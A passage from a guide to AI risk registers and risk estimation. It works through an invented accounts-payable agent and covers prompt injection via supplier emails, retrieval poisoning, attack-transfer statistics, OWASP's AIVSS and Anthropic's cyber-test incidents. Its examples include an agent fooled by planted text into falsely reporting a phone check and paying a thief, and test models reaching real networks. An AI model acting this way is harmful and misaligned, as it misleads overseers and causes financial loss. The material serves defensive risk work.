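| Model version | The provider's exact version name or date | Test results apply only to that version |
| Tools and rights | What the agent can do, with limits | They set a ceiling on most of the harm |
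| Untrusted inputs | Everything outsiders can write to or influence, including saved notes | An attack can enter through any of them |
| Assumed controls | Each control the estimate relies on, and whether code, a model or a person operates it | The estimate is wrong if a control is missing or weak |
| Warning indicator | Something staff can count | It can show a change before a loss occurs |
| Review triggers | Events that reopen the entry early | An annual review may come months too late |

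Assumed controls are probably the easiest of these to leave out. Ghosh and colleagues define risk as the likelihood and severity of a harm given its context and controls, so a risk estimate that doesn't list the controls is incomplete. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) found that many of the controls that developers used were agents or models, with the same weaknesses as the system they were checking. If an entry lists "second model reviews each payment", the entry's owner should ask whether the same email could fool both models.

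Sensible triggers for reviewing the entry include a model update, a new tool or permission, a new source of untrusted text, a change to a control the entry relies on, and a successful attack in testing or real use.

A company can add these fields to its existing register. The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* includes a workbook for AI risks, but a company can use its existing register instead if that register tracks enough information.

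### Singapore's framework

GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* (ARC) is the most detailed public starting point for such a register. It went online in July 2025, and Khoo and colleagues described it in a paper that December. Singapore's national framework for agents refers readers to ARC for sample controls, according to Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI*.

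Under ARC, a central team keeps a reference list of risks, and developers select those that apply to their agent. Each risk must start in an element of the agent, involve a failure mode and lead to at least one hazard.

| Part of the risk | Options |
| --- | --- |
| Element: component | Model, tools, instructions, memory |
| Element: design | How agents connect, roles and access controls, monitoring and traceability |
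| Element: cognitive capability | Planning, delegating to other agents, choosing tools |
| Element: interaction capability | Conversation, images and sound, official communication, business transactions, web search, operating a screen, other software interfaces |
| Element: operational capability | Running code, managing files and data, managing systems |
| Failure mode | Agent failure, external manipulation, tool or resource malfunction |
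| Security hazard | Harm to data, applications, infrastructure and networks, or identity and access management |
| Safety hazard | Illegal activity (including weapons), discriminatory or hateful content, inappropriate content, harm to users, misrepresentation |

GovTech Singapore's *Interactive Risk Register* lists 46 risks and 88 controls. Its component and design risks apply to every agent, but its capability risks apply only to agents with the relevant capability. The entry for an agent that can't spend money, for example, can omit the risks of business transactions.

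The failure modes resemble the causes of tool misuse, with error and overreach combined under "agent failure". The elements differ from layers, though. ARC lists injection through websites under web search, where the attack enters, but the cause is in the model. A company that uses ARC should therefore still fill in the layer field.

ARC's general wording also leaves gaps. Its entry on unauthorised transactions describes an agent that exceeds its approval thresholds, roles or authorisation limits. A $7,840 payment to a thief is below the accounts-payable agent's limit, so it doesn't clearly fit that description.

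The framework ranks its controls by how essential they are:

- Level 0, or cardinal, controls are fundamental, and developers must adopt them as written.
- Level 1, or standard, controls leave developers some room to adapt them.
- Level 2, or best-practice, controls are recommendations for high-risk systems.

A control with a low level number can still be unreliable. Putting delimiters around untrusted text is a Level 0 control, although adaptive attacks usually beat such defences. Confirming a risky transaction through a separate channel, such as a phone call to the supplier, is only Level 2, but it is far more useful when an email gives new bank details. GovTech Singapore recommends a "comply-or-explain" approach, which lets a company depart from a control if it gives its reasons. The accounts-payable company should make the phone call compulsory.

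### The research agent

Khoo and colleagues apply ARC to an invented agent that searches the web and writes reports:

1. They identify its capabilities as planning, conversation and web search.
2. They combine the baseline risks with the risks of those capabilities, which gives 38 applicable risks.
3. They score each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood.
4. They keep the risks that score at least 3 for impact and at least 4 for likelihood. Ten remain.
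5. They look up the controls for those ten risks and find 17 for the developers to adopt or adapt.

Prompt injection through malicious websites scores 4 for impact, because a manipulated agent can cause harm outside the system and damage the company's reputation. It scores 5 for likelihood, because the attack has worked in real cases and the attacker needs no access to the system. Those cases are good evidence that the attack is feasible, but they don't show how often it would succeed against this agent.

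The published figures don't fully match. The paper's appendix has 28 rows instead of 38 and marks 9 as relevant. The main text refers to risks 53 and 54, although the register ends at 46, so the totals may come from an earlier version. Khoo and colleagues repeated the totals in the conference version of July 2026. The example is useful for demonstrating the method, which its creators say nobody has yet evaluated empirically.

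### What the relevance rule can drop

Requiring a minimum score on both scales can exclude a catastrophic risk because it is unlikely. In the research example, a risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 3 would drop out, while controversial content, with an impact of 3 and a likelihood of 4, stays in. GovTech Singapore's guidance for governance teams offers three other rules, which treat such cases differently.

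| Rule | Keeps a risk if | Impact 3, likelihood 4 | Impact 5, likelihood 3 | Impact 5, likelihood 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research example | Impact is at least 3 and likelihood at least 4 | Keep | Drop | Drop |
| Conservative | Both are at least 3, or impact is at least 4 | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Moderate | Both are at least 3 | Keep | Keep | Drop |
| Aggressive | Impact is at least 4 and likelihood at least 3, or impact is 5 | Drop | Keep | Keep |

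Oddly, the moderate rule drops an unlikely catastrophe that the aggressive rule keeps. Multiplying impact by likelihood doesn't solve this. GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers* appears to multiply them in a fact-checking example with a threshold of 9, where a risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 1 would score only 5. The simplest fix is to keep every risk with the highest impact score, however unlikely it seems.

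The period over which a loss is estimated can matter as much as the rule. On GovTech Singapore's scale, a loss below $10,000 scores 2 for impact. If the accounts-payable company scored a single $7,840 payment to a thief, all four rules would drop the risk, even if such a payment happened every week. A year of weekly payments would cost $407,680, which scores 4. The company should therefore score losses over a year, and adjust the dollar bands to its own size, as the guidance suggests.

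Some scores also depend on controls that go unrecorded once the risk is dropped. In the research example, untrusted text in the agent's instructions gets a likelihood of 1 because delimiters separate the developer's text from the user's. The risk then drops out, along with the requirement to keep the delimiters, so a developer could later remove them without knowing that a score relied on them. The company should therefore keep a separate list of dropped risks and their assumed controls, and reconsider those risks whenever a control changes.

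### One cause, several entries

A single prompt injection could make the accounts-payable agent pay a thief, email a contract to a rival supplier and use up its daily budget. Listing each loss as a separate entry with its own likelihood counts the injection three times.

Suppose each of the three losses has a 10% chance of occurring in a year. If they were independent, there would be a 27% chance of at least one loss and a 0.1% chance of all three. If one injection always causes all three, both chances are 10%. The average yearly loss is the same either way, but a company that assumed independence would be badly unprepared for a year in which all three occurred.

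In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an organisation connects another company's scheduling component to its customer-support agent. An attacker compromises the component, uses it to reach account-management functions, then moves on to agents that handle billing and refunds. Separate register entries for stolen data and financial manipulation could both omit the scheduling component that made them possible.

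Separate entries can also make one problem look like several. GovTech Singapore's fact-checking example keeps six risks, and four of them are prompt injection: through a poorly trained model, a tool that doesn't check its inputs, a malicious website and a malicious file. A reader who divided the budget by number of entries might give two thirds of it to prompt injection.

Another difficulty is that several risks can depend on the same control. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that some of their controls overlap, and their register lists human approval of high-impact actions against several risks. If the person giving that approval is tired, all of those risks increase.

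A cause-and-consequence diagram shows these connections. Risk analysts usually call it a bow-tie because the causes converge on one event and the consequences spread out from it. The numbers mark the controls on each path.

```
CAUSES                         EVENT                          CONSEQUENCES

Text in an email ---[1]---+                      +--[3][4]--> Thief paid
                          |                      |
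                          +--> Agent follows ----+--[3][5]--> Rival learns prices
                          |    planted text      |
Text in the index -[1][2]-+                      +--[6]-----> Budget gone, invoices unpaid
```

1. A detector scans incoming text.
2. Only contracts staff can add documents to the index.
3. A clerk approves payments and outgoing emails.
4. Code allows payments only to accounts in the supplier file.
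5. Code blocks emails to other suppliers once the agent has opened a contract.
6. Code caps spending.

The clerk's approval is on two of the three paths to a loss, but the company should count it as one safeguard. Using the diagram, the company estimates the likelihood of the central event once, then how often each consequence would follow. The register can keep an entry for each consequence if each entry refers to the central event.

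A diagram like this can't easily show a consequence that becomes a new cause. For example, a hijacked agent might save a false note that misleads it a month later. The company can draw a second diagram for the note and link it to the first.

### Who owns the entry

The model's provider and the deployer control different parts of the risk. A third company may have built the agent.

| What can change | Who can change it | What the deployer should arrange |
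| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's training, and the provider's own safeguards | Provider | Notice of updates, and time to test a new version before switching |
| Instructions, tools, loop and memory | Whoever built the agent | Approval before each change |
| Mailbox rights, payment limits and the supplier file | Deployer | A second person's approval for changes |
| Emails and attachments | Suppliers, and anyone who can email the company | Limits on what the agent can do after reading them |

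A provider's notice of a model update typically goes to the person who opened the account, perhaps a software engineer who has never seen the risk register, so the entry should name someone to pass the notice on. As a backup, the agent's program can record the model version the provider reports with each response and alert the owner if it differs from the version in the register. A company that buys a finished agent may not be able to add this check. eGovAU, a blog on digital government, points out that contracts affect how much control a buyer keeps over logs, tool access and model changes, so the company should negotiate these before signing.

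Someone at the deployer must decide whether the residual risk is acceptable, and that person needs the authority to lower a limit or switch the agent off. A provider can describe how often its model resists attack, but it doesn't know that this agent can pay $10,000 at a time or that the company tolerates $20,000 of misdirected payments a year. A contract might make the provider or the builder cover some losses, but the deployer must still decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

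It seems best to choose a risk's owner by the harm that could result instead of by the component that could cause it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe several agents that together approve a wrong payment, each with so small a part in the decision that nobody can establish which one caused the error. If the chief financial officer owns the risk of misdirected payments, somebody is accountable even when an investigation can't find the cause. The same agencies advise organisations to define risk ownership in their policies and to let designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need human approval.

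Large organisations first need to know which agents they have. GovInsider's *Singapore gears up to scale public sector's use of AI agents* reports that GovTech is building a registry that records who owns each agent and what it does, as the government prepares to give agents to about 150,000 public officers. Each agent's record could link to its entries in the risk register.

### Four entries for accounts payable

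These entries assume that the company starts a new session for each invoice. A real register would name the owners.

| Field | AP-1: Prompt injection | AP-2: Tool misuse | AP-3: Retrieval poisoning | AP-4: Unbounded resource use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source | A thief controls a supplier's mailbox | Suppliers A and B sell the same pallets, and the agent can read both contracts | A supplier emails an unsigned price amendment | A supplier's faulty system sends hundreds of huge attachments |
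| Failure | The model follows planted text and reports a phone check that nobody made | The model uses A's price to seek a discount from B | The search returns the amendment, and the model relies on it | The model works through each attachment until the run reaches its cap |
| Action | The agent gets a clerk to change the supplier file, then pays the new account | The agent emails A's price to B | The agent pays $29 a pallet instead of $28 | The runs use up the daily budget, and the program stops the agent |
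| Consequence | Loss of up to $10,000 per payment; the company still owes the supplier | Breach of confidentiality; A may end its discount | Overpayment of $280 on each invoice for 280 pallets | Late payments and penalties |
| Affected party | Company and supplier | Supplier A and company | Company | Suppliers and company |
| Layer | Model | Model and agent | Model and agent | Model and agent |
| Model version | Provider's version of 3 September 2026 | The same | The same | The same |
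| Tools and rights | Messages to clerks; payments up to $10,000 | Contract search; outgoing email | Contract search; payments up to $10,000 | All tools, within the daily budget |
| Untrusted inputs | Emails, attachments, saved notes | None needed, though an email could also cause it | Attachments, and notes based on them | Emails, attachments, tool results |
| Assumed controls | Code pays only accounts in the supplier file; a clerk phones the supplier before changing one | Code blocks emails to B once the agent has opened A's contract | Only contracts staff can write to the price index; code compares prices with purchase orders | Code caps each run and each day; clerks can process urgent invoices |
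| Warning indicator | Requests to change account numbers | Emails the rule has blocked | Invoice prices that differ from purchase orders | Runs that reach their cap |
| Review triggers | Model update; new phone procedure; attempted fraud | Model update; new email tool; change to the blocking rule | Model update; new document source; new search software | Model update; price change; rise in email volume |
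| Linked entries | AP-2, AP-4 | AP-1 | AP-1 | AP-1 |
| Owner | Chief financial officer | Purchasing director | Purchasing director | Financial controller |
| Response | Mitigate | Mitigate | Mitigate | Mitigate |
| Next scheduled review | 15 January 2027 | 15 January 2027 | 15 January 2027 | 15 January 2027 |
| Likelihood and impact before controls | | | | |
| Likelihood and impact after controls | | | | |

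Code already blocks direct payments to a thief's account, so AP-1 ends with a clerk changing the supplier file. The most important remaining control is a phone call, so the owner should check that clerks make the calls. AP-2 involves no attacker, so a register organised around attacks could easily omit it. The company would also need a fifth entry for a bill above its daily limit.

The estimates are blank because the company can't work them out from the descriptions alone. It needs to know how often emails like the one in AP-1 arrive, how often they fool this version of the model, and how often a clerk then skips the call.

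## Estimating likelihood, impact and residual risk

Entry AP-1 describes a thief who controls a supplier's mailbox and gets the accounts-payable agent to report a phone check that nobody made. To estimate how often this will cost the company money, someone has to multiply three figures:

losses per year = attempts per year × P(agent fooled) × P(later controls fail | agent fooled)

An attack success rate from a test can supply only the middle figure, so a result of 1% does not mean a 1% chance of a loss. The chance of a loss also depends on whether anyone attacks the company. The success rate itself depends on the testers' skill, as CAISI's adaptive attacks showed.

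The company's figures in the following estimates are all invented.

### From attempts to losses

Suppose thieves send the company 20 such emails a year, and each has a 1% chance of fooling the agent. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one fools it is 1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or 18%. If a clerk's phone call stops nine in ten of the frauds that get past the agent, the chance that any one email succeeds falls to 0.1%.

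| Emails a year | Chance of at least one loss, no phone call | With the phone call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |

Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failure. *IterInject* (2026) tests an automated attacker that rewrites its text after each failed attempt. The attacks that succeeded needed only a few versions on average.

Attackers can also reuse a text that works. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a rerun of 2,679 successful attacks from Gray Swan's public contest. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the attacks worked again. Suppose a thief sends 100 emails, each with a 1% chance of working until one succeeds. The thief then reuses that text for the remaining emails, each with a 50% chance. If nobody notices, reuse raises the average number of successes from 1 to about 19,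 while the chance of at least one success stays at 63%.

A successful attack on one company suggests that others are at risk too. The 44 attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 in the contest worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), attacks found on GPT-5 worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average.

Assuming independence can also overstate the risk. If one text in 100 always works and the rest never do, the average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who picks one text at random and sends it 100 times still has only a 1% chance of success.

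The clerk may also be more likely to fail when the agent does. A clerk who skips 10% of phone calls in general might skip 50% when the agent reports that someone has already called. The yearly chance of a loss from 20 emails would then be about 10% instead of 2%. The company should measure how often clerks skip the call after the agent has given them a false report. Such a report involves two common sources of residual risk that Khoo and colleagues list: weaknesses in the controls themselves, and interactions between an agent's capabilities.

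### How often attackers try

There is little public evidence on the number of prompt injection attempts. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a search of Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. Software picked out pages with typical injection phrases, a Gemini model assessed whether the text looked out of place, and people checked the results. Most pages found by a simple search were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection.

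Google reported that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace they would triple in a year. Google gave no counts, so the rise could be from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The attacks were mostly crude. Some businesses tried to make assistants recommend them, and a few pages contained commands to delete the user's files. One site tried to lure AI readers to a page that never stops loading, which could waste an agent's budget. Google expects attacks to become both more common and more sophisticated.

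The archive leaves out most social media and contains no private email, which is how an attack would reach the accounts-payable agent. A search for known phrases would also miss a message that looks like an ordinary office procedure. The study is reasonable evidence of growing interest among attackers, but it doesn't provide a number for the company's register.

Incident databases have a reporting bias, which may be why OWASP found few prompt injections in them even though practitioners rank that risk highly. Help Net Security reports that misinformation ranked near the top in the incident data but near the bottom among practitioners, perhaps partly because a false answer is easier to see than a theft. Still, the data suggest that a risk register should estimate ordinary errors as carefully as attacks.

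A writer at the security company Sophos states in SC Media that the best-known prompt injection cases are still mostly research demonstrations and no widely understood disaster has yet hit a large organisation. This admission is more credible because Sophos has a commercial interest in the threat.

The company's own mailbox is probably its best source for estimating the number of attempts. Suppose staff caught 20 fraudulent requests to change account numbers last year. They may have missed others, and some of the 20 would have fooled a person but not an agent. Chance alone could put next year's count between about 12 and 29. The company might therefore start with an estimate of 20 attempts a year, with a range of 5 to 100.

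Errors that no attacker causes are easier to count, because the agent could make one on any email it handles. An agent that processes 100,000 emails a year with an error rate of 0.01% would make about ten errors.

### What zero successes show

Suppose the company tests its agent with *n* attacks and none succeeds. If the true success rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

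*p* = 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the highest rate consistent with the result at the 95% confidence level.

| Clean tests | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 20 emails at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 10% | 88% |
| 300 | 1% | 18% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2% |

So 300 clean tests can't rule out the 1% rate in the example. One common best guess, which is lower than the limit, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the results. This gives 1/302, or about 0.3%.

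The rule is valid only if the attacks in the test are a random sample of those the agent will face. Real attackers look for whatever the testers missed. Also, running 30 texts ten times each gives much less evidence than running 300 different texts once each.

The rule is more reliable for ordinary errors, because the company can draw a random sample from real work. If a clerk checks 300 of the agent's invoices and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be 1%. At 100,000 invoices a year, that would be 1,000 mistakes. The rule also applies to human controls. If clerks make the phone call in all 30 practice cases, they might still skip it 10% of the time.

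### Impact from the agent's rights

An estimate of impact should start with the worst thing the agent can do. If the agent could pay any account, the worst case would be $4 million a day. This ceiling is the most dependable figure in the estimate because it comes from the agent's permissions rather than from guesses about attackers.

Restricting payments to accounts in the supplier file lowers the maximum loss, but once a clerk has put the thief's account number in the file, every payment to that supplier goes to the thief until somebody notices. AP-1 lists a loss of up to $10,000 per payment, so it understates what one successful attack could cost.

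Suppose the packaging supplier bills $7,840 a week, and the company estimates the loss from one successful attack as follows.

| When somebody notices | Payments lost | Loss | Share of cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Within a week | 1 | $7,840 | 50% |
| After a month | 4 | $31,360 | 40% |
| After a quarter | 13 | $101,920 | 10% |

The average is $26,656. The company might recover some of the money, but it would also have to pay for an investigation and might receive its pallets late.

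Some harms shouldn't be given a monetary value. If an agent could injure somebody or publish private medical records, the risk register should list that harm separately, so that a low average cost can't hide it.

### A range instead of a single figure

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a widely used method for expressing security risks in money. It multiplies how often losses occur by how much each one costs. It splits the frequency into how often a threat acts and how often that action leads to a loss, much like the formula for AP-1.

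Analysts give each input a range that they are 90% sure contains the true value. A computer then draws a value from each range and simulates a year, and repeats this thousands of times. For AP-1, the inputs might be these:

| Input | Low | Best guess | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts per year | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Chance that one fools the agent | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| Chance that the clerk then skips the call | 5% | 10% | 50% |

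The company tolerates at most $20,000 of misdirected payments a year. If the inputs are independent of each other and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the results are approximately as follows.

| Estimate | Losses per year | Average yearly cost | Chance of losing more than $20,000 in a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best guesses multiplied together | 0.02 | $530 | 1% |
| Average over the ranges | 0.06 | $1,700 | 3% |
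| Pessimistic case, with only 5% of draws worse | 0.25 | $6,600 | 12% |

The average over the ranges is about three times the figure from the best guesses, because the high draws raise the average much more than the low draws lower it. Using only best guesses would therefore understate the risk.

The main objection to this method is that it can make guesses look like measurements, which is a fair criticism of anyone who reports only the $1,700. But the ranges show where the company knows least, and so where more evidence would help. They are widest for the number of attempts and the chance of fooling the agent, but practice calls with clerks are probably the cheapest evidence to collect.

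### The five-point matrix

Many companies instead score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and look up the pair in a coloured grid. GovTech Singapore's framework uses such scales. The method takes minutes, requires no data and works well for sorting a long list, but the grid has several faults as a measure of risk.

Suppose a likelihood of 2 means a 1–10% chance per year, a likelihood of 3 means 10–50%, and an impact of 3 means a loss of $10,000–$100,000.

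| Risk | Chance per year | Loss | Average yearly cost | Matrix score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1% | $10,000 | $100 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| B | 9% | $90,000 | $8,100 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| C | 11% | $11,000 | $1,210 | 3 × 3 = 9 |

Risks A and B get the same score, although B costs 81 times as much on average. C scores higher than B despite costing much less, so a company that relied on the scores would treat C before B.

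A matrix can also hide a large total risk. If the company split AP-1 into a separate entry for each supplier, every entry might fall into a low band even though the total risk stayed the same. The matrix also hides improvements within a band, so a control that cuts the likelihood from 9% to 2% appears to have no effect.

People also interpret the labels differently. Khoo and colleagues rate the likelihood that a hypothetical coding agent deletes files or databases as 4 out of 5, because similar tools have done so, yet they describe such failures as relatively rare. Stating a frequency, such as "once in ten years", would remove the ambiguity.

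It seems best to use the matrix to choose which risks deserve a closer look, then estimate those risks in money. For AP-1, this requires three ranges and a table of losses, which a finance team could prepare in an afternoon.

### OWASP's AIVSS

AIVSS, a system from OWASP, scores weaknesses in agents from 0 to 10. It starts from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard severity score for software flaws. A CVSS score reflects how an attacker reaches the flaw, what access the attack requires and how much damage it can do.

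AIVSS adds an uplift to this base score for features that could make the flaw worse in an agent:

uplift = (10 − CVSS base) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS base + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum covers ten features, and each scores 0 if absent, 0.5 if limited and 1 if fully present:

- acting without human approval
- access to powerful tools
- control through natural language
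- decisions based on the surrounding context
- unpredictable behaviour
- reasoning that is hard to trace
- memory that lasts between sessions
- changing identities or permissions
- work with other agents
- the ability to modify itself

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.50 if nobody has reported an exploit. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or no controls, 0.83 for partial controls and 0.67 for strong, validated controls.

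In one of OWASP's examples, a disgruntled employee poisons the document store of a public-relations agent, which then leaks internal data. The calculation goes like this:

1. The CVSS base score is 5.8, or medium, partly because the attacker needs high privileges.
2. Six factors score 1, three score 0.5 and changing identity scores 0, for a sum of 7.5.
3. The uplift is (10 − 5.8) × 0.75 × 0.97 = 3.06.
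4. With no mitigation, the final score is 5.8 + 3.06, which rounds to 8.9, or high.

Strong mitigation would reduce the score to 5.9, which is medium.

A register that uses an AIVSS score should record the version, because the formula has changed between drafts. An earlier OWASP draft multiplied the average of the CVSS base and the factor sum by the threat multiplier, which would have given 6.5 instead of 8.9 for the same inputs. Control through natural language has also replaced goal-driven planning in the list of factors. The example calculation comes from version 0.8, which Huang (2026) announced on 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. The security vendor Spektion describes 0.8 as still current in mid-2026.

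OWASP warns that its scores are ordinal. They rank weaknesses, but the difference between 5 and 6 may not equal the difference between 9 and 10. OWASP therefore tells users not to average scores, and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are critical. This is good advice, but the same problem affects the formula, which adds and multiplies ordinal scores.

OWASP also considers a difference meaningful when it crosses a boundary between severity bands, as between 6.8 and 7.2. That seems too generous. OWASP's example of an attacker who gradually changes an assistant's goal has a CVSS base of 2.1 and an AIVSS score of 7.1, which is high. Two careful assessors could easily disagree about whether to give one factor 0.5 or 1, and choosing 0.5 would lower the score to 6.7, which is medium.

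The mitigation factor is also too coarse for measuring residual risk. It cannot go below 0.67, so even the strongest controls lower a score by only a third, and a control that stops 90% of attacks can get the same credit as one that stops 99.9%. OWASP calls this floor provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report results.

AIVSS is more useful for choosing a type of fix. When the uplift is much larger than the base score, OWASP advises limiting the agent's tools, memory or autonomy, because patching the underlying flaw would barely reduce the risk. The score doesn't measure the number of attempts or the dollar losses, so it can't be used to estimate the likelihood or impact of AP-1.

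A draft from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, also adds ordinal scores for severity and likelihood. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the draft rates jailbreaks, and the Forum advises against relying on it during the comment period, which ends on 21 December.

### Accepting, reducing or refusing the risk

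A tolerance of $20,000 a year is incomplete without a probability, because no control can guarantee that losses will never exceed it. Suppose the company decides that the chance of exceeding $20,000 in any year must stay below 5%. It could then apply these rules in order:

1. **Refuse** the risk if the worst loss the agent could cause would ruin the company or seriously injure someone, however unlikely it seems. Remove the tool or permission that makes it possible.
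2. **Accept** the risk if the chance of exceeding the tolerance is below 5% even in the pessimistic case. Record the assumptions and a review date.
3. **Reduce** the risk if it meets the 5% limit only on best guesses. Add a control or collect better evidence, and keep the agent's limits low in the meantime.
4. **Refuse** the risk if no affordable control brings even the best guess below 5%.

If the best guess is above 5% but an affordable control could lower it, the company should add the control and estimate again before running the agent.

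The rules use the pessimistic case because attackers adapt, and because a company that wants to deploy an agent may choose optimistic figures. As a result, the company may pay for controls it doesn't need, but it can avoid some of that cost by collecting evidence that narrows the ranges.

With the current controls, AP-1 has a 1% chance of exceeding the tolerance using best-guess estimates and a 12% chance using pessimistic ones, so the company should reduce this risk. Better injection detection might help, but nobody could be sure how much it would help against a new attack. Limiting the loss is more dependable. Ordinary code could allow one payment to a changed account, then hold further payments until a second clerk confirms with the supplier that the money arrived.

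If the hold works, each successful attack costs one payment of $7,840, so losses would exceed $20,000 only if at least three attacks succeeded in a year. The chance of that is about 0.2%, even in the pessimistic case. The hold also cuts the average yearly loss from $1,700 to about $500, so it would pay for itself if it cost less than about $1,200 a year.

The company can now complete the fields that AP-1 left blank.

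| Field | AP-1: Prompt injection leading to payments to a thief |
| --- | --- |
| Attempts | 20 a year (range 5–100), from last year's fraudulent requests |
| Chance of fooling the agent | 1% (0.1–3%), for the model version of 3 September 2026 |
| Chance that a clerk skips the call | 10% (5–50%); practice calls still to come |
| Before controls, if the agent could edit the supplier file | 18% chance of a loss per year; $7,840–$101,920 per successful attack |
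| After current controls | 2% chance of a loss per year on best guesses; same loss range |
| Chance of exceeding $20,000 in a year | 1% on best guesses; 12% in the pessimistic case |
| Decision | Reduce |
| Added control | Code holds further payments to a changed account until a second clerk confirms the first |
| Residual risk after the hold | 2% chance of a loss per year on best guesses; $7,840 per successful attack |
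| Chance of exceeding $20,000 after the hold | About 0.2% in the pessimistic case |
| Final decision | Accept, once a test shows that the hold works |
| Accepted by | Chief financial officer |
| Reopen if | The model changes, fraudulent requests exceed 100 a year, a clerk skips a practice call, or a payment gets past the hold |

The residual estimate assumes that the hold never fails. If the second clerk just trusts the first, the larger losses become possible again, so the company should test the hold with a false confirmation before the chief financial officer signs the entry.

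## Evidence over the life of the system

The accounts-payable company has agreed to accept entry AP-1 once a test shows that the hold on changed accounts works. The test will support that decision on the day it takes place, but the agent may run for years while its model, tools and documents change. The company therefore also needs to know what evidence to collect at each stage and when to stop relying on it.

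### Three claims about a control

"We have a control for that" can mean that the control exists, that it works, or that it still works, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Proof for the payment hold | What people often offer instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It exists | The settings of the live payment program, read on a known date | A design document that describes the hold |
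| It works | A tester changes an account and orders two payments, and the program refuses the second, even after a false confirmation | A screenshot with the hold switched on |
| It still works | The same test, repeated since the last change to anything the hold depends on | Last year's test report |

Suppose that six months after the test, a developer adds a fast route for urgent payments, and the route skips the hold. The old report is still accurate about the day of the test, and the hold is still in the code, but a thief can now take several payments.

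The amount of testing needed depends on the kind of control. The hold is ordinary code, so one well-designed test of each route through the payment program is strong evidence that it works. Testing a detector requires many varied attempts.

### Isolation that nobody had verified

The attacks on real organisations during Anthropic's cyber tests were possible because a control was missing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the simulated networks, had left the machines connected to the internet. Neither company knew until Anthropic searched its records in July, although the earliest of the three incidents it disclosed that month dated from April.

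Trying to load a public web page from inside the test environment could have disproved the claim in a minute. Anthropic wrote that careful checks of every internet route and real-time monitoring would have exposed the problem sooner. Nobody outside reported the problem either. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion. A lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence that a system is isolated.

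Anthropic later had to correct its count of incidents. Its first search covered 141,006 runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. In August, while preparing files for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, staff found more runs with internet access, and these included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. Finding them again is a useful check on the search, but the four incidents were similar, so the search could still have missed a different kind.

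Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check that the environment is isolated before every evaluation, and to have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real runs begin.

The accounts-payable company could make the same mistake with a test copy of its agent. If an engineer copies the live settings, the test copy may hold a working key to the payment service, and every successful test attack would send real money. Before testing, someone should tell the copy to pay one cent into the company's own account, and check with the bank that nothing arrived.

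### Building an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. A safety case is an assurance case about safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and notes their history in safety-critical industries.

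A risk register records an estimate, while an assurance case gives the reasons for believing it. The case has four parts:

- The claim is a statement about a particular system and use that could turn out to be false.
- The argument explains why the evidence, if sound, supports the claim.
- The evidence consists of test results, settings, logs and counts.
- The defeaters are facts that would make the claim, or a step in the argument, false.

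For AP-1, the main claim might be that the agent, with the model version of 3 September 2026 and its current tools, has less than a 5% chance of losing more than $20,000 in a year to wrong payments caused by prompt injection.

Even if planted text sometimes fools the model, money can leave only through the payment tool, which pays only accounts in the supplier file. A thief therefore needs a clerk to change the file, and then gets just one payment before the hold applies. Since no payment can exceed $10,000, losing more than $20,000 would take at least three successful attacks.

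| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The agent can send money only through the payment tool | Rights read from the live system; failed attempts to pay by other routes | The agent finds a bank password in an old email |
| 2. The tool pays only accounts in the supplier file | Refused test payments to other accounts | Another program can edit the file |
| 3. Clerks phone suppliers before changing an account | Unannounced practice requests, some with a false report that a call has taken place | Clerks recognise the practice requests, or call the number in the email |
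| 4. The hold stops a second payment | The test with a false confirmation | The agent can mark the first payment as confirmed |
| 5. No more than 100 fraudulent requests arrive each year | Counts from the mailbox | Staff miss the most convincing ones |

Claim 3 looks weakest because it depends on busy people, and it could fail together with claim 4 if the second clerk just trusts the first.

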